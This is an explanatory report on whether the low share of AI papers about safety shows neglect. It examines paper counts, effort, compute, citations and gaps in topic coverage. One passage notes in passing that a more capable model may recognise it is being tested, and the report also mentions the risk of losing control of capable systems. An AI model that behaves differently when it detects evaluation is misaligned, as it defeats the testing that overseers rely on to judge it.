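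## What does a share of papers show about how much safety research is done?

A safety share of 2 or 3 percent shows that most AI papers are about other things. People usually cite the share to argue that researchers neglect safety, but it shows neglect only if papers are a fair measure of effort and that effort is less than the problem needs.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known argument based on this share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, and gave as evidence that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

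They cite two sources for the range. One is ETO's Research Almanac, which they consulted in February 2024, two months before the 2 percent figure made the news. The other is *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), which used a CSET map that groups papers by their citations to one another. Toner and Acharya used a keyword search to find 42 groups that might be about safety, then read samples of titles and abstracts and kept eight. Those eight groups held 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn what its goal should be). The map's AI groups held over 1.9 million papers, so Toner and Acharya concluded that safety might be less than 1 percent of AI research (derived: 15,197 ÷ 1,900,000 = 0.8 percent).

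Toner and Acharya called their analysis exploratory. They expected many safety papers to be in groups they had left out, and some papers in the eight groups they included were not about safety. The upper end of the range, 3 percent, presumably allows for error in the Almanac's figure. ETO's latest data, for 2019 to 2024, put the share at 3 percent.

*Safety Research & Resources*, an undated wiki page with a section on publication trends in 2024 and 2025, repeats the range of 1 to 3 percent in the present tense. The same list gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1 between investment in capabilities and in safety. A paper share of 1 to 3 percent would mean about 32 to 99 other AI papers for every safety paper, so the two ratios differ by a factor of at least 100 (derived: 10,000 ÷ 99). The list also compares over $100 billion of company spending with about $10 million of public-sector safety research,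 which gives the same 10,000 to 1 but leaves out whatever the companies spend on safety themselves.

Other recent arguments that safety research is neglected are not based on a count of papers. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), over 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. The think tank CNAS (2025) told the US government that some research will stay underfunded if commercial incentives alone guide it. CFG's *We have no science of safe AI* compares AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance.

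In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) explains why markets might leave such a gap. Companies fix failures that customers notice, such as bad service from a chatbot. They have less reason to pay for basic research on how models behave, or for research on accidents among many interacting agents, where liability is unclear. Kraprayoon suggests that US agencies could move 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research funds to security and reliability. This argument would hold whether safety's share of papers were 2 percent or 20 percent, because it concerns particular kinds of research that companies have less reason to fund.

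### Papers as a measure of effort

One paper may take a student a few weeks, and another may take a large team a year and millions of dollars of computing. If safety papers took more work than others, safety's share of effort would be higher than its share of papers.

We can calculate how much more work they would have to take. If safety papers are a fraction s of all papers, and each takes r times as much effort as another paper, safety makes up a third of all effort when r = (1 − s) ÷ 2s. A third is the share of budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for. The last column is derived:

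| Papers counted | Safety share | Effort per safety paper needed to reach a third |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017–2022 | 2% | 24.5 times |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | 3% | 16 times |
| ICLR and ICML, 2026 | 8.3% | 5.5 times |

The average safety paper is unlikely to take 16 times as much work as the average AI paper. It could even take less, since testing a finished model usually costs much less than training one.

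Computing power is a more direct measure of what a company puts into each activity. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a hypothetical company that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety then has 5 percent of all computing power but 9 percent of the power used for research (derived: 5 ÷ 55). Gan points out that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. Measuring computing power therefore involves the same labelling problem as counting papers.

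Papers also appear some time before or after the spending that pays for them. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares timelines of funding and publications and finds that money and research attention rarely coincide, with one often following the other by years. A rise in this year's papers may therefore be weak evidence about this year's budgets.

### Safety work that never becomes a paper

Safety researchers publish much of their work as workshop papers, reports and forum posts. Silva and Oduro describe the field as a community that developed mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and sources. Companies would add that they build safety into their products. Semafor noted that OpenAI was not among the major contributors in ETO's data, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more and more of the company thought about safety all the time.

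How much uncounted work affects the share depends on what the count already includes. ETO's data include arXiv, so a safety workshop paper posted there is already in both the numerator and the denominator, but most reports and forum posts are in neither. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the French think tank CeSIA estimates that about 500 people work at non-technical organisations for AI safety governance. ETO's latest window averages about 9,300 safety articles a year among 308,000 AI articles (derived: 56,000 ÷ 6 and 1,850,000 ÷ 6). If each of those 500 people wrote five uncounted reports a year, adding the 2,500 reports would raise the share from 3.0 to 3.8 percent (derived: 11,800 ÷ 310,500).

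If ETO missed only safety works, it would have to have missed about 143,000 of them over the six years, two and a half times as many as it found, for the share to reach 10 percent (derived: 0.9x = 185,000 − 56,000).

The narrow conference counts are more sensitive to work they leave out. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 744 safety papers in 2025. If researchers produced another 744 comparable pieces of safety work elsewhere, counting them would raise the share from 6.1 to 11.5 percent (derived: 1,488 ÷ 12,993). But a fair comparison would also add other AI research that never reached a conference, including the capability research that companies keep private.

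### Are all AI papers a fair comparison?

Many AI papers apply existing methods to problems in medicine or engineering. A paper that uses a standard model to predict wear in a bearing doesn't make AI more powerful, so it seems odd to expect safety research to keep up with such papers. This is a reasonable objection to using all AI papers as the denominator, and a narrower denominator raises the share of safety papers.

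How much the share changes depends on how many papers are left. Removing medicine alone raises ETO's share only to about 3.4 percent. If a fifth of the articles in ETO's latest window advanced AI methods, and all the safety articles were among them, the share would be 15 percent (derived: 56,000 ÷ 370,000). But many of ETO's safety articles are about applied systems, such as a medical classifier that has to work on poor scans. If half of the safety articles were about applied systems and we removed those too, the share would be 7.6 percent (derived: 28,000 ÷ 370,000).

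Applied papers can also create risk. Kraprayoon warns that unreliable systems become more dangerous as people use them for medical diagnosis, financial decisions and military work, so a reader worried about those failures should keep applied papers in the denominator. For the danger of losing control of very capable systems, a better comparison is between papers on that danger and papers that make such systems more capable. No published count makes exactly that comparison, but counts from the main conferences come closer than those from ETO's collection because most conference papers are about methods.

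### Does safety research have to keep pace?

Semafor also reported an objection based on the number of safety papers rather than their share. According to this objection, 30,000 papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and there were probably few papers on car safety before the Model T went on sale.

This is a good objection when a problem needs a fixed amount of work. If someone proves that a method for checking a model is sound, nobody has to repeat the proof each time another AI paper appears. Other work grows with the number of models, since each new one needs testing, and some grows with their ability, since a more capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

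Suppose a field publishes 200 safety papers among 10,000 AI papers one year, and 400 among 40,000 some years later. The safety share has halved, from 2 to 1 percent. A problem that needs 1,000 safety papers in total would take five years at the first rate and two and a half at the second, so the field is making faster progress on that problem despite its smaller share. But if every 100 AI papers bring one new system, and each system needs two safety papers, then the field publishes all 200 papers it needs in the first year and only 400 of the 800 it needs in the later one.

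A fixed amount of safety work becomes a smaller share as the total grows, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge illustrates. Gan recounts that the company promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. If its total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total (derived: 20 ÷ 10). Gan's model assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of computing power, whatever the amount. On that assumption, a company whose computing power doubles has to double the amount it gives to safety to keep learning about safety at the same speed.

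Progress in AI might also solve some safety problems without separate safety research. Bengio and colleagues accept that larger models are more robust in some respects, but argue that other kinds of robustness do not improve with size, or even get worse, and that most of the open problems need dedicated work. If they are right, more capable systems need more safety research, and a falling share would be a bad sign. A low but steady share is harder to interpret, because nobody has measured how much safety work each new generation of systems requires.

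### Would more research help?

The head of CeSIA accepts that the risks are severe but thinks that research is not what is holding safety back. In SaferAI's rating of AI companies' safety practices, the best company scored 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices already found in the industry would score 59 percent, 24 points higher, without any new discovery. US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, which suggests that persuading policymakers is the more neglected job.

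The Singapore Consensus reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For images of child abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards. More papers on detecting such images would raise the safety share without removing that obstacle.

But the same document says that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. The head of CeSIA agrees that nobody knows how to align an AI system much smarter than people, and considers research the way to find dangers no one has thought of. The objection therefore weakens the neglect argument only for problems with known solutions. It has little to do with the size of the share.

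### What a citation-weighted share would show

Safety papers are cited more, on average, than AI papers overall. In its first release, ETO reported an average of 33 citations per safety article, compared with 16 for all AI articles. In the second release, the averages were 28 and 16.

A citation-weighted share counts each paper by the number of times other researchers have cited it:

citation-weighted share = (safety papers × their average citations) ÷ (all AI papers × their average citations)

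For the first release, this gives 990,000 citations to safety articles out of 19.2 million, or 5.2 percent (derived: 30,000 × 33 and 1,200,000 × 16), about twice safety's 2.5 percent share of articles. The second release has no total for AI articles, but if safety's share of articles was 2 percent, its share of citations was 3.5 percent (derived: 2 × 28 ÷ 16). By this measure, safety gets a small share of other researchers' attention, but a larger one than its share of papers.

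The second release included many articles from 2023, which had little time to collect citations. Its lower average therefore does not necessarily mean that safety papers had become less influential.

A few famous papers can also raise an average. According to Toner and Acharya, one 2015 paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) had over 6,000 citations by 2022. It predates ETO's first window, but a hundred papers cited as often would account for about 60 percent of all citations to safety articles in that window (derived: 600,000 ÷ 990,000). The typical safety article may have far fewer citations than the average of 33.

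Part of the difference comes from who writes the papers. Americans wrote 40 percent of the safety articles in the first release, compared with 18 percent of all AI articles. They also wrote 58 percent of the most-cited tenth of the safety articles, so an American safety article was about twice as likely as any other to be in that tenth (derived: 0.58 ÷ 0.40 = 1.45 and 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70). If American articles on any AI topic get twice as many citations as others, the mix of authors alone would give safety articles about 1.2 times the average number of citations (derived: (0.40 × 2 + 0.60) ÷ (0.18 × 2 + 0.82)). The actual ratio was 2.1, so most of the difference has some other cause.

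Citations are a weak guide to whether research made anything safer. Researchers may cite a paper on attacks because it is the standard reference, or cite an alignment paper because they used its method to make a product more helpful. If ETO's classifier mislabelled a few widely cited general papers as safety research, they would also raise the average number of citations per safety paper.

### Why a rising share can miss serious risks

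A rising share also doesn't show that researchers are paying more attention to the worst dangers. Some topics become popular because they are prestigious or easy to test. Of the 6,154 robustness papers that Toner and Acharya found, 72 percent were in a group almost entirely about adversarial examples (derived: 4,406 ÷ 6,154). Toner and Acharya suspected that the topic's prestige had drawn researchers away from related problems.

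Researchers disagree about which dangers are worst. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, who told *Rolling Stone* that machines overtaking people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They argue that racism against Black people has already been catastrophic and that safety research should treat it that way. In their paper, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors called for work on both present and future harms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that peer-reviewed safety research already covers a wide range of risks and is not mainly about human extinction.

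Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and that only 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. Their sorting rules partly explain this, because a paper mainly about discrimination goes into the ethics class. The rules matter less for their finding that only three of 254 papers focused on race, in any class, described racial harm as a safety problem. They worked from abstracts, so they may have missed harms discussed only in the full papers.

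Chalkidis and Søgaard found a similar gap for harms to ordinary users. Of the papers they searched from leading conferences, two dealt with addiction to AI systems and none with people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Strauss and colleagues found that research on the safety of AI agents was also notably absent at the leading companies up to March 2025, although the companies' work on alignment and testing was growing quickly.
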